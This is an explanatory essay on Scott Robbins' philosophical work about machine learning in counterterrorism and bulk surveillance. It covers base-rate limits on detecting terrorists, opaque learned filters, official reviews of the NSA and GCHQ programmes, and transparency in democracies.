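# Scott Robbins on Machine Learning in Counterterrorism and Mass Surveillance

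## What does Scott Robbins ask about machine learning in counterterrorism?

Scott Robbins is a philosopher of technology who writes on the ethics of artificial intelligence, especially its use by police, intelligence agencies and armed forces. In the doctoral thesis *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism* (2021), Robbins asks how people can keep meaningful control over machine learning when a state uses it to counter terrorism. Machine learning software learns from examples how to sort inputs, instead of following rules that people have written. Control over it is meaningful when it is good enough that a person can fairly be held responsible for what the software does. The decisions at stake include whom to watch closely, whom to keep off an aeroplane, whom to detain and whom to kill in a drone strike.

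Robbins chose counterterrorism because its goal is good. In January 2021, Robbins told Delta, the news site of Delft University of Technology, that nobody wants terrorists to harm innocent people. The argument could therefore focus on the conditions under which a state may use AI to pursue that goal effectively and ethically.

### Career and writings

After a bachelor's degree in computer science at California State University, Chico, in 2006, Robbins worked as a software developer for several employers, then took a master's degree in ethics and technology at the University of Twente in 2013. Robbins began doctoral research at Delft in January 2017, with Seumas Miller as supervisor and Ibo van de Poel as co-supervisor, and defended the thesis on 22 January 2021. Robbins then held research posts at the University of Bonn. According to the profile page there, CASSIS's *Dr. Scott Robbins*, Robbins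 doubts that AI is a grand solution to social problems and thinks it "should be boring". Robbins is now a postdoctoral researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, according to KIT's *Scott Alan Robbins, PhD*, and listed that affiliation on two papers in 2026.

Most of the thesis also exists as separate articles and book chapters, in slightly different versions. The earliest, a 2017 paper with the philosopher Adam Henschke on transparency as a guard against a slide into authoritarian rule, became chapter 3. It is titled *The Value of Transparency* in the thesis' references and *Designing for Democracy* in Robbins' *Curriculum Vitae* of June 2022. Chapter 1, on machine learning and national security, appeared in the *Palgrave Handbook of National Security*, and chapter 2, on the ethics of bulk data collection, in the collection *Counter Terrorism: The Ethical Issues*. The second half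 of the thesis started as journal articles about AI in general. In one, Robbins and Aimee van Wynsberghe argue against building moral reasoning into machines. Robbins wrote the other two alone, on whether AI systems must explain themselves and on the limits within which a machine may operate.

A chapter on facial recognition, subtitled "Neither a Ban Nor a Free-for-All", is not part of the thesis. It appears in *Counter-Terrorism, Ethics and Technology* (2021), an open-access volume that Robbins edited with Henschke, Alastair Reed and Miller. Robbins has since continued to write about the subject in *The Many Meanings of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) and *What Machines Shouldn't Do* (2025). In the newest piece on security, *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and five colleagues (2026) go through the systems that armed forces use or are developing. Robbins wrote the part on intelligence and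 targeting.

### Written rules and learned ones

Robbins explains what counts as AI with a maze. A programmer can solve one particular maze by writing down the turns in order, but that program will fail in every other maze. A better program follows the wall until it reaches the exit, which works in many mazes the programmer has never seen. Robbins counts the wall-following program as AI because it copes with a new environment and appears to pursue a goal. He classes it as "good old-fashioned AI". It is still rule-based automation, meaning software that follows rules people wrote and can read, so it is possible to find out why it turned left at a junction.

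A machine learning program gets its rule from training on examples rather than from a programmer. To build a program that recognises cats, developers collect many pictures, label each as containing a cat or not, and run a training procedure that adjusts a very long list of numbers inside the program until its answers agree with the labels. The program can then sort pictures that nobody has labelled. The developers did not choose any of those numbers for a reason, and in a large network they usually cannot identify which ones represent whiskers. This leads to opacity, which means that nobody, including the system's makers, can state the reasons for a given output.

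Banking shows what an agency gains by replacing explicit rules with machine learning. A rule that flags cash deposits above $10,000 is easy to inspect, but that also makes it easy to evade by depositing slightly less. Robbins contrasts such rules with the products of ThetaRay, an Israeli company whose software searches transactions for anomalies, including patterns that no investigator had yet linked to money laundering. According to Robbins, the software can find patterns that people cannot because it weighs considerations too complex for them to follow.

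That is a little too strong. A pattern that nobody had noticed may be simple to state once it is found, and some learned models, such as short decision trees, are readable from the start. Robbins' worry applies to opaque models, but these include the deep neural networks behind face and speech recognition and the large language models that came into wide use after he finished the thesis.

Robbins also does not treat opacity as a fault in itself. If a program classifies moles as cancerous more accurately than dermatologists do, the lack of an explanation for its classifications is no reason to reject it. Opacity is a problem for a terrorist watch list, because a person on the list loses some freedom and is owed a justification.

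### Bulk data and the Snowden disclosures

Software for identifying terrorists has to train on data about known terrorists and many other people. This links machine learning to bulk data collection, in which an agency gathers data on a whole group even though most of its members are not under suspicion. Robbins explains that an agency collecting only the records connected with the leader of Islamic State is doing targeted collection. Collecting every record going into or out of Syria because many terrorists operate there is bulk collection, and the agency knowingly takes in data about Syrians who have nothing to do with terrorism.

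The public learned the scale of such collection in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists many secret documents. The documents showed that the NSA copied traffic from fibre-optic internet cables and obtained data from Google, Facebook and other companies through a programme called PRISM. Robbins says PRISM gave the agency direct access to the companies' servers, which the companies denied. Another programme, XKeyscore, reportedly let analysts search unfiltered traffic that the agency stored for up to five days.

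Robbins observed in 2020 that the practice had not slowed down after the disclosures and that several countries were writing it into law, as Britain had done in 2016. In *A Trade-off Worth Making*, Robbins (2026) points out that law enforcement agencies now buy location data from data brokers, companies that compile and sell profiles of consumers. Buying the data requires no interception and gets around laws against agencies collecting it themselves.

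Agencies have more data than analysts could read in any useful time, which is the main practical argument for having software sift through it. Advocates also argue on moral grounds that nobody has violated your privacy if a program goes through your messages and no human sees them. Robbins reports this argument but does not endorse it.

### Five security uses, and where some of them stand in 2026

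Robbins surveyed the field as it stood in 2020 and described five uses of machine learning, including smart cameras, voice identification, financial monitoring and propaganda removal. Smart cameras recognise faces and number plates and flag events such as falls or fights as they happen. Voice identification matches a recording to a speaker. A European Union project tried to use it to find criminals and terrorists in social media posts and intercepted calls, and NSA analysts described their own system as "Google for voice". Financial monitoring searches for laundered money and terrorist funds. To remove propaganda, the British Home Office had software trained on more than a thousand Islamic State videos, and Facebook and Google were running or building their own classifiers.

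The remaining use, attack prediction, was the most speculative. The hope was to predict where the next attack would happen using data on past attacks and the communications before them. Robbins also cites a 2017 proposal by Azizan and Aziz to find potential terrorists on Twitter by measuring how positively people write about terms such as "bomb", "ISIS" and "Muslim". Even without testing the software, one can see that this method is religiously biased by design, because it counts positive words about Muslims towards a terrorism score.

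Of the five, face recognition has the fullest public record today. London's Metropolitan Police ran a six-month pilot with fixed cameras in the borough of Croydon. According to the force's figures in SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and officers made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 passers-by. The force planned to put such cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. The campaign group Big Brother Watch wants the force to stop until Parliament has legislated, and cites the case of a man whom police wrongly arrested after a false match. McConvey's *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (2026) reports that in October the British immigration enforcement service set its own rules for the technology, covering watchlists, cooperation with police and accuracy thresholds.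 Neither programme is specifically for counterterrorism, but a camera that compares faces with a watchlist works the same way whoever is on the list.

The evidence on intelligence and war is weaker, because much of it comes from companies' advertising or from leaks. Wood and colleagues describe a face-search system from the American company Clearview AI, which claims to have 10 billion images and has offered its services to Ukraine. The company Primer sells software that it says picks out Russian speech in intercepted audio, translates it and summarizes it. This software is similar to the voice systems of 2020, but it identifies what speakers say rather than who they are. The successor to attack prediction, an Israel Defense Forces system called Lavender, is more troubling. It gives each person in a database a risk score based on signs such as phone records, social media connections and frequent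 changes of address, and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action. Outsiders know about it mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts.

These systems have different problems. False matches and racial bias are serious concerns for face search, while software that processes intercepted speech is more likely to mistake a harmless local idiom for a threat. Wood and colleagues therefore want researchers and officials to name the system they mean instead of arguing about "AI". This is a change for Robbins, who used "AI" and "machine learning" interchangeably through most of the thesis.

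### Deciding first what the tool is for

Robbins' guiding question is how to ensure meaningful human control over AI in counterterrorism. By 2020, some researchers wanted AI systems to explain their outputs, others wanted to give machines moral reasoning, and companies and public bodies had issued so many lists of ethical principles that scholars had begun to study them. Robbins objects that most of these proposals assume AI may be used for any purpose. Under them, an agency may try to predict who will become a terrorist, so long as it follows the principles or adds an explanation. Robbins argues that a state should first decide what machine learning should do, and only then work out how to do it well.

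Robbins draws a comparison with surveillance cameras in children's bedrooms. We say that such cameras do not belong there, rather than installing them and then writing rules to protect the children's privacy.

The example illustrates the order of the questions, but it makes the first step look easier than it is. Many parents keep a camera in a child's bedroom as a baby monitor, and few people object. We object to a camera that strangers or the state can watch through. So our verdict on the use already depends on who operates the device and under what restrictions, which Robbins wants to leave for the second step. The same will hold for many security uses. Whether a city should accept face recognition in a railway station may well depend on whose faces are on the watchlist and how soon the police delete images of everyone else. Robbins could reply that some uses are unacceptable under any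 restrictions, which is all the thesis needs for its main claim. But he would then have to identify those uses, and an example on which everyone already agrees helps little with that.

A purpose can also change after a state has settled it. Henschke and colleagues warn of mission creep, in which a technology adopted for an exceptional threat becomes a normal part of life, and they note that China has given domestic terrorism as one justification for its "social credit system". In London the purpose is broad from the start, since the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition* page describes the technology as a way to help identify people who have broken the law. A justification for using facial recognition to find suspected bombers does not automatically cover everyone the police would like to find.

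Robbins has kept to this order of questions. In the abstract of *What Machines Shouldn't Do*, on the philosophy index PhilPeople, he argues that existing attempts at meaningful human control fail because their proponents did not first settle what machines should and should not do.

Robbins says that AI, unlike land mines and chemical weapons, is not unethical in principle, and that a state may use its power to improve the services it provides. His favourite example is a police department in Massachusetts that uses speech recognition so that officers on patrol can dictate their reports and notes. The officers say this helps prevent ambushes because they no longer have to write with their heads down. Speech recognition also makes mistakes, and a wrong word in a police report can do harm, but the officer who dictated the report knows what it should contain and can correct it.

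## Can machine learning find terrorists?

Before discussing privacy, Robbins asks whether software can pick terrorists out of a population. This is harder to check than dictation software, where an officer can see whether the words are right. He calls effectiveness a necessary condition for justifying mass surveillance. Surveillance harms the people under it, and an ineffective system has no benefit that could justify that harm. If smart cameras keep picking out innocent people and missing the guilty, we can reject them without mentioning privacy.

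In *Data Collection* (2021), Dempsey draws the same lesson from several years on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US government watchdog. Dempsey warns that civil liberties advocates who take the power of big data for granted may leave out the most important reason for ending a programme, that it doesn't work.

The condition is easy to accept, but "works" needs a measure, and the most familiar one is misleading.

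### Accuracy, precision and recall

Robbins imagines 1,000 people who buy plane tickets to the same destination, 20 of whom are terrorists. A program that clears everybody is right about 980 of them, so it is 98% accurate even though it finds no terrorists. Its recall, the share of terrorists it flags, reveals the failure because it is 0%. Robbins says its precision, the share of flagged people who are terrorists, is also 0%. This is a small mistake, because the program flags nobody and its precision is therefore zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

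Now suppose that the program flags 10 passengers and 9 of them are terrorists. Precision is 90%, but recall is only 45%, since 11 of the 20 terrorists board the plane unnoticed. Accuracy has risen from 98% to 98.8%, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would see little difference between a useless program and one that finds almost half the terrorists.

An agency can usually raise recall by accepting lower precision. Many classifiers give each person a score, and someone has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold flags more terrorists and more innocent people. Robbins illustrates this with social media. Extremists in the United States used "big luau" as code when they talked about killing police officers, and a filter that flags the phrase will also flag Hawaiians inviting friends to a pig roast. When platforms remove more terrorist posts, they also suspend more journalists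 who write about terrorism.

Robbins says that the two measures will always be in tension. That is true of a single program with an adjustable threshold, but a better program or better data can improve both. No program can determine how many innocent people an agency may stop to catch one more terrorist.

### When almost nobody is a terrorist

The airline example assumes that one passenger in 50 is a terrorist, which strongly favors the software. Robbins takes 100,000 as a high estimate of the number of terrorists in the world. Among 7.7 billion people, that is a base rate of about 0.0013%, or one person in 77,000. The thesis gives the rate as 0.000014%, which is about a hundred times too low. As a fraction, 0.000014 is roughly right, so the percent sign was probably added without multiplying by 100.

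Take a detector that sounds excellent: it flags 99% of terrorists and only 1% of everyone else. Among the 1,000 passengers it would flag about 20 terrorists and 10 innocent people, so two alarms in three would be right. Among 7.7 billion people it would flag 99,000 terrorists and about 77 million innocent people. Precision would fall to about 0.13%, or one correct alarm in 780, although the detector is exactly the same. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the rate of false alarms among innocent people, then

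precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

When b is tiny, the false alarms in the second term far outnumber the correct alarms. For even half the alarms to be right, the detector could flag no more than about one innocent person in 78,000.

No agency screens the whole world, but screening a smaller population helps only if terrorists are more common in it. In *Machine Learning Against Terrorism*, Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci (2020) consider an algorithm that screens 10 million people with 99.9% accuracy. It would still misclassify 10,000 of them. At the worldwide base rate, about 130 of the 10 million would be terrorists.

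Leaked documents about SKYNET, an NSA program, give figures from a real attempt. According to McKendrick's *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism* (2019), SKYNET searched the phone records of 55 million people in Pakistan for patterns of use like those of a few known terrorist couriers. At a setting that caught half of the known couriers, it reportedly flagged 0.008% of innocent users. Even this very low rate means about 4,400 innocent people among the 55 million. McKendrick applies the rate to the whole population of Pakistan and gets about 15,000. Other accounts of the leak give a false alarm rate of 0.18%, which would mean 99,000 of the phone users.

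### Too few examples to learn from

The scarcity of terrorists also causes problems during training. Robbins points out that almost all the training data will have nothing to do with terrorism, so a program can score 99% by labelling everything harmless. He thinks "lone wolf" attackers would be especially hard to learn to detect, because there have been so few of them.

Verhelst and colleagues raise a similar doubt, based on three known problems in machine learning. The first is this imbalance between the classes. Developers can train the program on a smaller, balanced selection, but that selection contains little of the variety of innocent behaviour, so the program may do well in training and badly in use. The second is the "curse of dimensionality". Terrorists differ in their motives, planning and communication, so a program needs many details about each person, and every added detail increases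 the number of examples it needs. The third is that many details produce spurious correlations. With enough columns in the data, an irrelevant detail such as shoe size may correlate with terrorism by chance.

The shortage of known terrorists seems to me the more serious of these problems. Developers can partly correct an imbalance by giving the rare cases more weight, but they cannot do much about having only a few hundred cases, all different. Verhelst and colleagues consider adding the names on US watch lists to the training data, but reject the idea because the lists include many people by mistake.

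They are more hopeful about predicting where and when ordinary crimes will happen, and cite accurate forecasts of car theft in New York. Thefts are frequent and resemble one another. Simple profiles of terrorists, by contrast, have low precision and low recall. McKendrick calculates from British data that fewer than 0.03% of male converts to Islam are ever convicted of terrorism, and that more than 90% of convicted terrorists are not male converts. A rule that flagged every male convert would therefore have a precision below 0.03% and a recall below 10%.

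### The Home Office's video classifier

One system in Robbins' survey seems to avoid these problems. According to the Home Office's *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online* (2018), its software detected 94% of Islamic State propaganda videos "with 99.995% accuracy". Robbins correctly reads the 94% as recall, and he takes the 99.995% to be precision. A precision that high would mean one mistake in every 20,000 videos flagged.

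The Home Office's 99.995% is the share of harmless videos that the software leaves alone. The Home Office said that if the software analysed a million randomly selected videos, only 50 would need human review. Channel 4 FactCheck's *The government is fighting ISIS online but could it censor journalists* explains that these 50 are the harmless videos that the software would flag by mistake. The Home Office and the developer, ASI Data Science, admitted that the claim about human review was wrong, since a reviewer has to watch every flagged video to find the mistakes.

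The software's precision depends on how much propaganda people upload. If a million videos include 100 from Islamic State, the software catches 94 of them and wrongly flags 50 others, so its precision is about 65%. If only 10 are from Islamic State, precision drops to about 16%.

Those would still be useful results, and the task is much easier than finding terrorists. The developers had more than 1,000 examples, and they chose to focus on official or nearly official productions, which resemble one another. A reviewer can also settle a doubtful case by watching the video. But a random sample contains few videos that only look like propaganda. ASI could not tell Channel 4 FactCheck whether the software flagged footage of the Syrian war more often than other material. Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative website Bellingcat, had reason to worry about this, because YouTube's software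 had already removed some of his videos as extremist.

### Opponents who change their habits

Even if a program learns the right patterns, those patterns may change. Robbins contrasts counterterrorism with games such as chess, where the rules stay the same and the result is clear. Terrorists who learn that an agency is monitoring mobile phones switch to disposable prepaid phones, exchange SIM cards, or move to encrypted applications such as Signal. People have also fooled particular vision systems with make-up or a printed sign worn on the body. The habits of the innocent majority change too. When most people moved from text messages to WhatsApp, normal phone use changed, and so did what counts as unusual.

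Robbins concludes that a program trained on old data "will be useless", and that relying on it could leave criminals undetected and innocent people under constant surveillance. The claim that it will be useless is too strong as a general rule. Spammers and fraudsters also adapt to avoid detection, but spam filters and fraud detectors remain useful because their owners retrain them on a steady supply of new cases. Counterterrorism agencies lack such a supply, so Robbins's objection is strongest when combined with the shortage of examples.

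One possible solution is to look for anomalies instead of known patterns, as ThetaRay's banking software does. This doesn't require labelled examples of terrorists, but most people who behave unusually are harmless, so the base rate problem remains.

### Labels, and the word "terrorist"

A program that learns from labelled examples also learns the mistakes and prejudices of whoever labelled them. Robbins worries that past files are mostly on jihadists of Middle Eastern appearance, while most terrorists in the United States now appear to be white right-wing extremists. A program trained on those files would treat Muslims unfairly and miss the attackers it was meant to find.

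Robbins takes his main evidence from criminal justice. He cites a ProPublica analysis of 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, where risk software was 77% more likely to rate black defendants at higher risk of committing a future violent crime. Robbins blames the training data, but the figure alone does not show what caused the gap in scores.

Robbins' remedy is to collect and label data more carefully. Yee (2025), in *Construct Validity in Automated Counterterrorism Analysis*, doubts that this is enough, because there may be no agreed fact for the labels to record. A review of more than 100 definitions of terrorism found at most one common element, the production of violence. Governments disagree about whether a state can commit terrorism, and a Saudi law of 2014 counted calling for atheism as terrorism. The meaning also shifts over time, which Yee calls "validity drift". The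 word first described the French revolutionary government's violence against its own people, so a program trained on cases from that period would miss nearly every attack we call terrorism today. Validity drift differs from Robbins' moving target because the terrorists may behave exactly as before while the officials who label them change their minds.

Some of Yee's evidence is weaker than the rest. To show that models of terrorism disagree, Yee compares two models. One predicts the type of weapon used in an attack with 95% accuracy, and the other predicts where attacks will happen, with a false alarm rate of up to 21%. The models predict different things, so the difference between their scores is little evidence that they disagree. An agency can also avoid much of the dispute by choosing a narrower target, such as people trying to buy explosives.

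Yee accepts that narrow uses can be legitimate and concludes that agencies should, at most, use machine learning to identify particular people already judged to be terrorists. Searching for a known person, such as Osama bin Laden, avoids the problem of defining terrorism. But the base-rate problem remains, because one wanted man in a crowd of millions is an even rarer target than terrorists in general.

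### Using a weak detector to rank leads

Low precision matters less if an analyst treats a flag as a reason to look again rather than as a verdict. Almost everyone flagged by the detector with 99% recall and a 1% false alarm rate is innocent, but the people it flags are about a hundred times more likely to be terrorists than people picked at random. A second test of the same quality, applied only to them, would leave about 98,000 terrorists and 770,000 innocent people, which raises precision to about 11%. A third would raise it above 90%.

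This calculation assumes that the tests' errors are independent, but in practice they seldom are. A journalist who phones militants for interviews may look suspicious in phone records, travel records and web searches. Later checks need a different kind of evidence, such as an analyst's knowledge of what the person does for a living.

In *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security*, Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva (2020) support this limited use. The British signals intelligence agency GCHQ commissioned their study, which relies largely on confidential interviews with officials and others in the field. They find it "neither feasible nor desirable" to build systems that predict what an individual will do. But they expect gains from software that gathers information from several sources and flags items for a person to review, provided it doesn't screen out relevant context merely because that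 context wasn't statistically significant in past cases.

McKendrick reports that before the 2017 suicide bombing in Manchester, an experimental algorithm had picked out the bomber as someone who deserved closer investigation. This case supports going further because it shows that such a program can point to a real attacker in advance. To judge the program's precision, we would also need to know how many other people it picked out. Even a good lead can help prevent an attack only if someone follows it up in time.

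The kind of follow-up matters as much as the number of false alarms. SKYNET's 4,400 mistaken flags might be manageable if analysts only checked existing files, but they would be intolerable as a basis for arrests or drone strikes.

Much of this evidence predates today's models. Babuta and colleagues cite GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as an example of rapid progress. Newer language models translate and summarise far better, and many can learn a new sorting task from a few examples because they have already been trained on vast amounts of text. This weakens the objection that there are too few terrorists to train on, at least for written material. The base rate is still low. Newer models could overcome this by raising far fewer false alarms, but public tests of them on this task are scarce, and Yee's 2025 paper includes none.

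### What official reviews found

Two governments have allowed reviewers to check secret programmes against actual cases, with different results. In Britain, David Anderson, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, examined the intelligence agencies' powers to intercept communications in bulk, acquire communications records in bulk, and hold large personal datasets. His *Bulk Powers Review* (2016) found a "proven operational case" for all three. Other methods could sometimes have worked, but Anderson judged that they would often have been slower, more dangerous or more intrusive. The case studies covered espionage, cyber-defence and child sexual abuse as well as terrorism.

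The American programme that collected telephone records did much worse. It gathered the numbers, times and lengths of calls to, from and within the United States. The oversight board asked the intelligence agencies for every instance in which the records had helped. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation, although Dempsey had expected the programme to be useful. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin, who was sending small sums to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him without it.

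Under scrutiny, officials scaled back their claims about bulk surveillance. In June 2013 the director of the NSA cited 54 cases in which bulk programmes had contributed to the agency's understanding of terrorist plots or helped to disrupt them. By December he said the telephone records had played a part in eight cases. Congress replaced the telephone records programme in 2015 with a narrower one, which the NSA stopped in 2019.

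The same board did find value in collection under Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. That programme is more intrusive in one way, because it collects the content of messages, but it targets the accounts of particular foreigners outside the United States.

These reviews answer only part of Robbins' question. They examined whether having the data helped investigators, and the data can help an analyst who starts from a known suspect's phone number even if no program can pick out an unknown terrorist from the same records. Anderson's favourable verdict therefore supports some bulk collection but does not show that machine learning can find terrorists in the data the agencies collect.

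## When may a democracy collect data in bulk, and what must its citizens know?

David Anderson's review found that bulk powers helped British investigators. But a useful programme can still be unjust to people who are not suspected of anything and whose data it collects, so Robbins treats bulk collection as wrong unless the state can justify it. He assumes that it is useful and asks what else is needed to justify it.

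Neither the rules for police nor those for wartime intelligence fit bulk collection against terrorists. Police officers need grounds for suspecting a particular person, must keep the intrusion in proportion to the crime, and may not intrude where a gentler method would do. Intelligence agencies in wartime work under few limits. Terrorism is a crime, so the police rules seem to apply, but some groups attack the state as a whole, and bulk collection takes in people whom no officer could name as suspects. Robbins therefore turns to just intelligence theory, an ethics of spying that Michael Quinlan, a former British defence official, and others adapted from just war theory. War involves killing and spying involves eavesdropping and deceit, all of which are normally wrong, so a state needs a good reason to begin either and limits on how it proceeds.

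Robbins applies the theory to the filter, the test an agency uses to decide which intercepted data to keep. Few people would object to a filter that keeps everything connected with Osama bin Laden, but an agency would need a much stronger case for one that keeps everything entering or leaving Syria. On this view, people can approve or condemn particular filters, but not bulk collection as a whole.

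### When an email counts as collected

Robbins follows an email through four stages to find the point at which collection happens. First, a splitter on a fibre-optic cable copies the email, and the agency's equipment holds the copy briefly. Second, the filter checks the copy and discards it if it doesn't match. Third, the agency stores a matching email on its servers. Fourth, an analyst searches the stored data and reads the email.

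Robbins says that the agency has collected the email at the third stage. He compares this to airport security, where every bag goes through the machine, but we would hardly say that the staff had taken your bag because it was on the conveyor belt. They take it when the machine diverts it to the inspection table. The NSA collects most of the world's internet traffic if copying counts as collection, but only a tiny fraction if only storage counts.

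The comparison works only if nobody can open the copies before the filter has run. The XKeyscore programme reportedly let analysts open them earlier. Robbins says that in such a case the agency has collected everything without a filter, which it could justify only if the world's entire internet-using population posed a threat.

Even without such access, the airport comparison makes bulk collection look better than it is. Passengers know about the machine and get their bags back within a minute, while the sender of an email doesn't learn that it was copied. The agency could also start keeping more of the copies by changing a setting. Robbins admits that nothing in the physical world matches the first stage exactly.

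### Four tests for a filter

As a just cause for collecting data, Robbins asks for evidence that the group described by the filter is organising a terrorist attack against the state doing the collecting. If a captured fighter reveals that a man called Bob Jones is going to attack Nebraska, an agency has a just cause for collecting Bob Jones's messages. The expectation that threats will continue, as they always have, is not a just cause for collecting everybody's messages.

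This would rule out almost every bulk filter if read literally. Some people in Syria may be organising an attack on the United States, but the people of Syria as a whole are not. If evidence about some members of the group is enough, however, almost any large country would qualify. One of Robbins' own sample filters asks whether a message uses encryption tools that terrorists are known to use, and the users of such a tool may have nothing else in common. The test of just cause rules out collecting data without a specific threat, but does little to limit how many people an agency may include once there is one.

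Proportionality requires weighing the harm of a programme against the good it does. Robbins can't say which is greater, because the relevant facts are hard to get. Besides the loss of privacy, he counts damage to companies as a harm. Snowden told people to avoid Dropbox, Google and Facebook, and the email provider ProtonMail advertised that only Swiss courts could make it hand over data. In *Bulk Surveillance in the Digital Age*, Murray and Fussey (2019) encounter the same difficulty when they apply human rights law. Secrecy hides the benefits, and a successful investigation usually draws on several sources, so it is hard to credit any one of them. The harm is also hard to measure, because nobody can easily count the people who stayed away from a website or a meeting because of surveillance.

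Murray and Fussey also reject the common argument that collection does little harm if it is limited to communications data, meaning records of who contacted whom, when and from where. An official could quickly search these records to list everyone who attended a protest march and had also been in touch with an opposition group. Finding the same people by reading messages would take far longer.

Just war theory forbids attacks on the innocent, even for a good end. Robbins leaves open whether bulk collection breaks this rule. An agency can argue that it wants only the terrorists' data and that collecting everyone else's is collateral damage, but it knows beforehand that nearly all the data will belong to innocent people.

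A filter can have a just cause and still fail the test of right intention, for instance if a real terrorist threat justifies collecting data in Afghanistan but the state wants the data to influence Afghan elections. Intentions can also change, since a filter keeps running long after the decision to use it. Robbins imagines that Britain had collected all data entering and leaving Ireland to fight the Irish Republican Army. The IRA is no longer the threat it was, so an agency that kept the filter because the data might be useful one day would have lost its original justification. In the version of the chapter published in *Counter-Terrorism* (Miller, Henschke and Feltes 2021), Robbins says explicitly that an agency should tie data to the reason for its filter and delete the data when that reason no longer holds.

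This rule limits one of the main attractions of bulk data, the ability to look into the past. An agency that identifies a suspect today would like to see that person's calls from last year. Deletion may also be incomplete, because erasing records does not remove their influence from a model already trained on them.

The test of proper authority concerns who may collect data. Robbins sees nothing wrong with the NSA asking Google for bin Laden's emails, since Google stores emails so that its customers can read them. But if a law forces a company to keep records for counterterrorism that it would otherwise delete, the company is running an intelligence programme, which is the state's job. Robbins argues that the state should not make anyone keep data that isn't essential to national security, and should not leave essential data with firms that hackers may break into and whose main aim is profit.

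The dilemma leaves out data that is both useful to the state and dangerous for it to hold. If a company holds the records, the agency has to ask for particular ones, and someone outside the agency knows that it asked. Robbins says this changes the procedure but not the outcome unless the company is free to refuse. But a judge who has to approve each request can change the outcome even if the company has no choice.

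### Why Robbins rejects learned filters

The filters in Robbins' examples are lists of plain questions, such as whether a message came from Syria. In principle, a person could get the same result by printing every email and sorting them by hand. Murray and Fussey quote an official account of a search that worked this way. In 2010, intelligence about an al-Qaeda plan to send attackers to Europe described the distinctive way they would communicate. GCHQ and its foreign partners searched bulk data for that pattern and identified some of the would-be attackers, and arrests followed in several countries.

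An agency could train a deep neural network on terrorists' past communications and use it to select which new messages to keep. Robbins argues that such a filter cannot have a just cause, because the agency would need evidence about the group the filter selects, and nobody, including the programmer, can describe that group. The agency would then be searching everyone's data for suspicious patterns, and no official could justify any particular selection.

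The complaint about searching everyone's data applies to both kinds of filter, because the question about Syria also has to run on every message. Robbins has also already said that an agency has not collected a message that a machine checks and throws away. His point about description is a stronger reason to distinguish the filters. An official defending the Syrian filter in court can produce evidence about Syria, which the judge can find unconvincing. If the filter is a neural network, the official can offer its error rates but can't say who the selected people are or why they pose a threat.

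Robbins does not consider combining a readable filter with a learned one. An agency could first use a readable filter for which it has a just cause, such as one that selects traffic to and from a town where terrorists live, and then use a learned model to discard most of the selected traffic. The judge would be able to consider a describable group, and fewer innocent people's messages would be stored. Someone would still have to check that the model wasn't simply keeping the messages of one ethnic minority. A complete ban on learned filters would rule out this combination, even though the combination reduces the amount of data an agency keeps.

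Robbins weakens the case for a complete ban on AI filters. In the thesis, he considers the reply that a more accurate filter is better for privacy, however opaque it is. He answers that terrorists keep changing how they communicate, so it will be very hard to show that a model is more accurate than a readable filter. But he concedes that a model would be acceptable if it proved robust and effective, though he thinks this highly improbable. If a filter needs a describable group, accuracy can't provide one, so accepting such a model replaces an objection of principle with a prediction about performance. Yet the chapter's conclusion lists "not using artificial intelligence as filters" among its constraints, with no exception. The version in *Counter-Terrorism* keeps the ban but omits the concession.

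I think the concession is right. Readable filters go out of date as well. A rule that keeps every message sent with a certain encrypted app will keep far more innocent messages once the public starts using the app. An official can at least see why that rule has failed and rewrite it. Only repeated testing would reveal that a learned filter had failed, so an agency using one would have to keep proving that it works.

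### What citizens need to know

Citizens can't judge whether a filter is just if they don't know it exists. Robbins and Henschke (2017) argue in *Designing for democracy* that this ignorance threatens democracy. They describe an "informational deficit". States have always known things their citizens did not, but bulk collection greatly increases what a state knows about its citizens while they learn nothing more about the state.

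Robbins and Henschke accept that the United States and Britain are far from being North Korea, but they are concerned about representation. A democratic government acts in its citizens' name, and its legitimacy depends on whether they can withdraw their support, which they can't do over a programme they have never heard of.

The paper sets two goals. Ensurance means safeguards that stop a state from becoming authoritarian, and assurance means that citizens have grounds for knowing the safeguards exist. A strict court that supervised every filter in complete secrecy might provide ensurance but no assurance. If the court approved everything, a minister's speeches about it might calm the public without giving people grounds for confidence.

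Ensurance is also easier to claim than to achieve. Robbins and Henschke say it requires the state to inform its citizens "or their representatives" about the collection. Their example of such a representative is the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret. That court had been approving the collection of Americans' telephone records for years before Snowden made it public, so the programme went ahead even though the state had, by this standard, informed a representative.

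Robbins and Henschke blame two kinds of opacity for the deficit. Technical opacity means that ordinary people struggle to understand how bulk collection works. Their example is Senator Ted Stevens, who called the internet "a series of tubes" and had a vote on how to regulate it. Algorithmic opacity affects even experts. But much of what the public doesn't know about the NSA's cable taps, such as which filters it uses, is secret. A clear diagram can help people understand the technology, but they won't learn the secret details unless the government decides to publish them.

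Robbins and Henschke use value sensitive design to close the gap. This method turns moral values into requirements that engineers can build into a system. A bulk collection system should be able to audit its own data for information about citizens, so that the agency can remove that information and report how much it found. The government should report how well the system prevents terrorism. It should also adopt and publish a policy against leaving moral decisions, such as whether to put someone on a no-fly list, to an opaque algorithm alone.

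The audit may itself intrude on privacy, because to find out whether an unknown email address belongs to an American, an analyst may have to look into its owner more closely than anyone otherwise would. Checking a random sample would intrude on fewer people and still give the public an estimate, although it would leave most citizens' data in place. The audit also does not protect foreigners. Robbins counts the privacy of innocent Syrians in his chapter on bulk collection, but an argument from representation protects only the people the state represents. Foreigners therefore still need the tests from just intelligence theory, however open a government is with its own citizens.

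### The chilling effect and the case for secrecy

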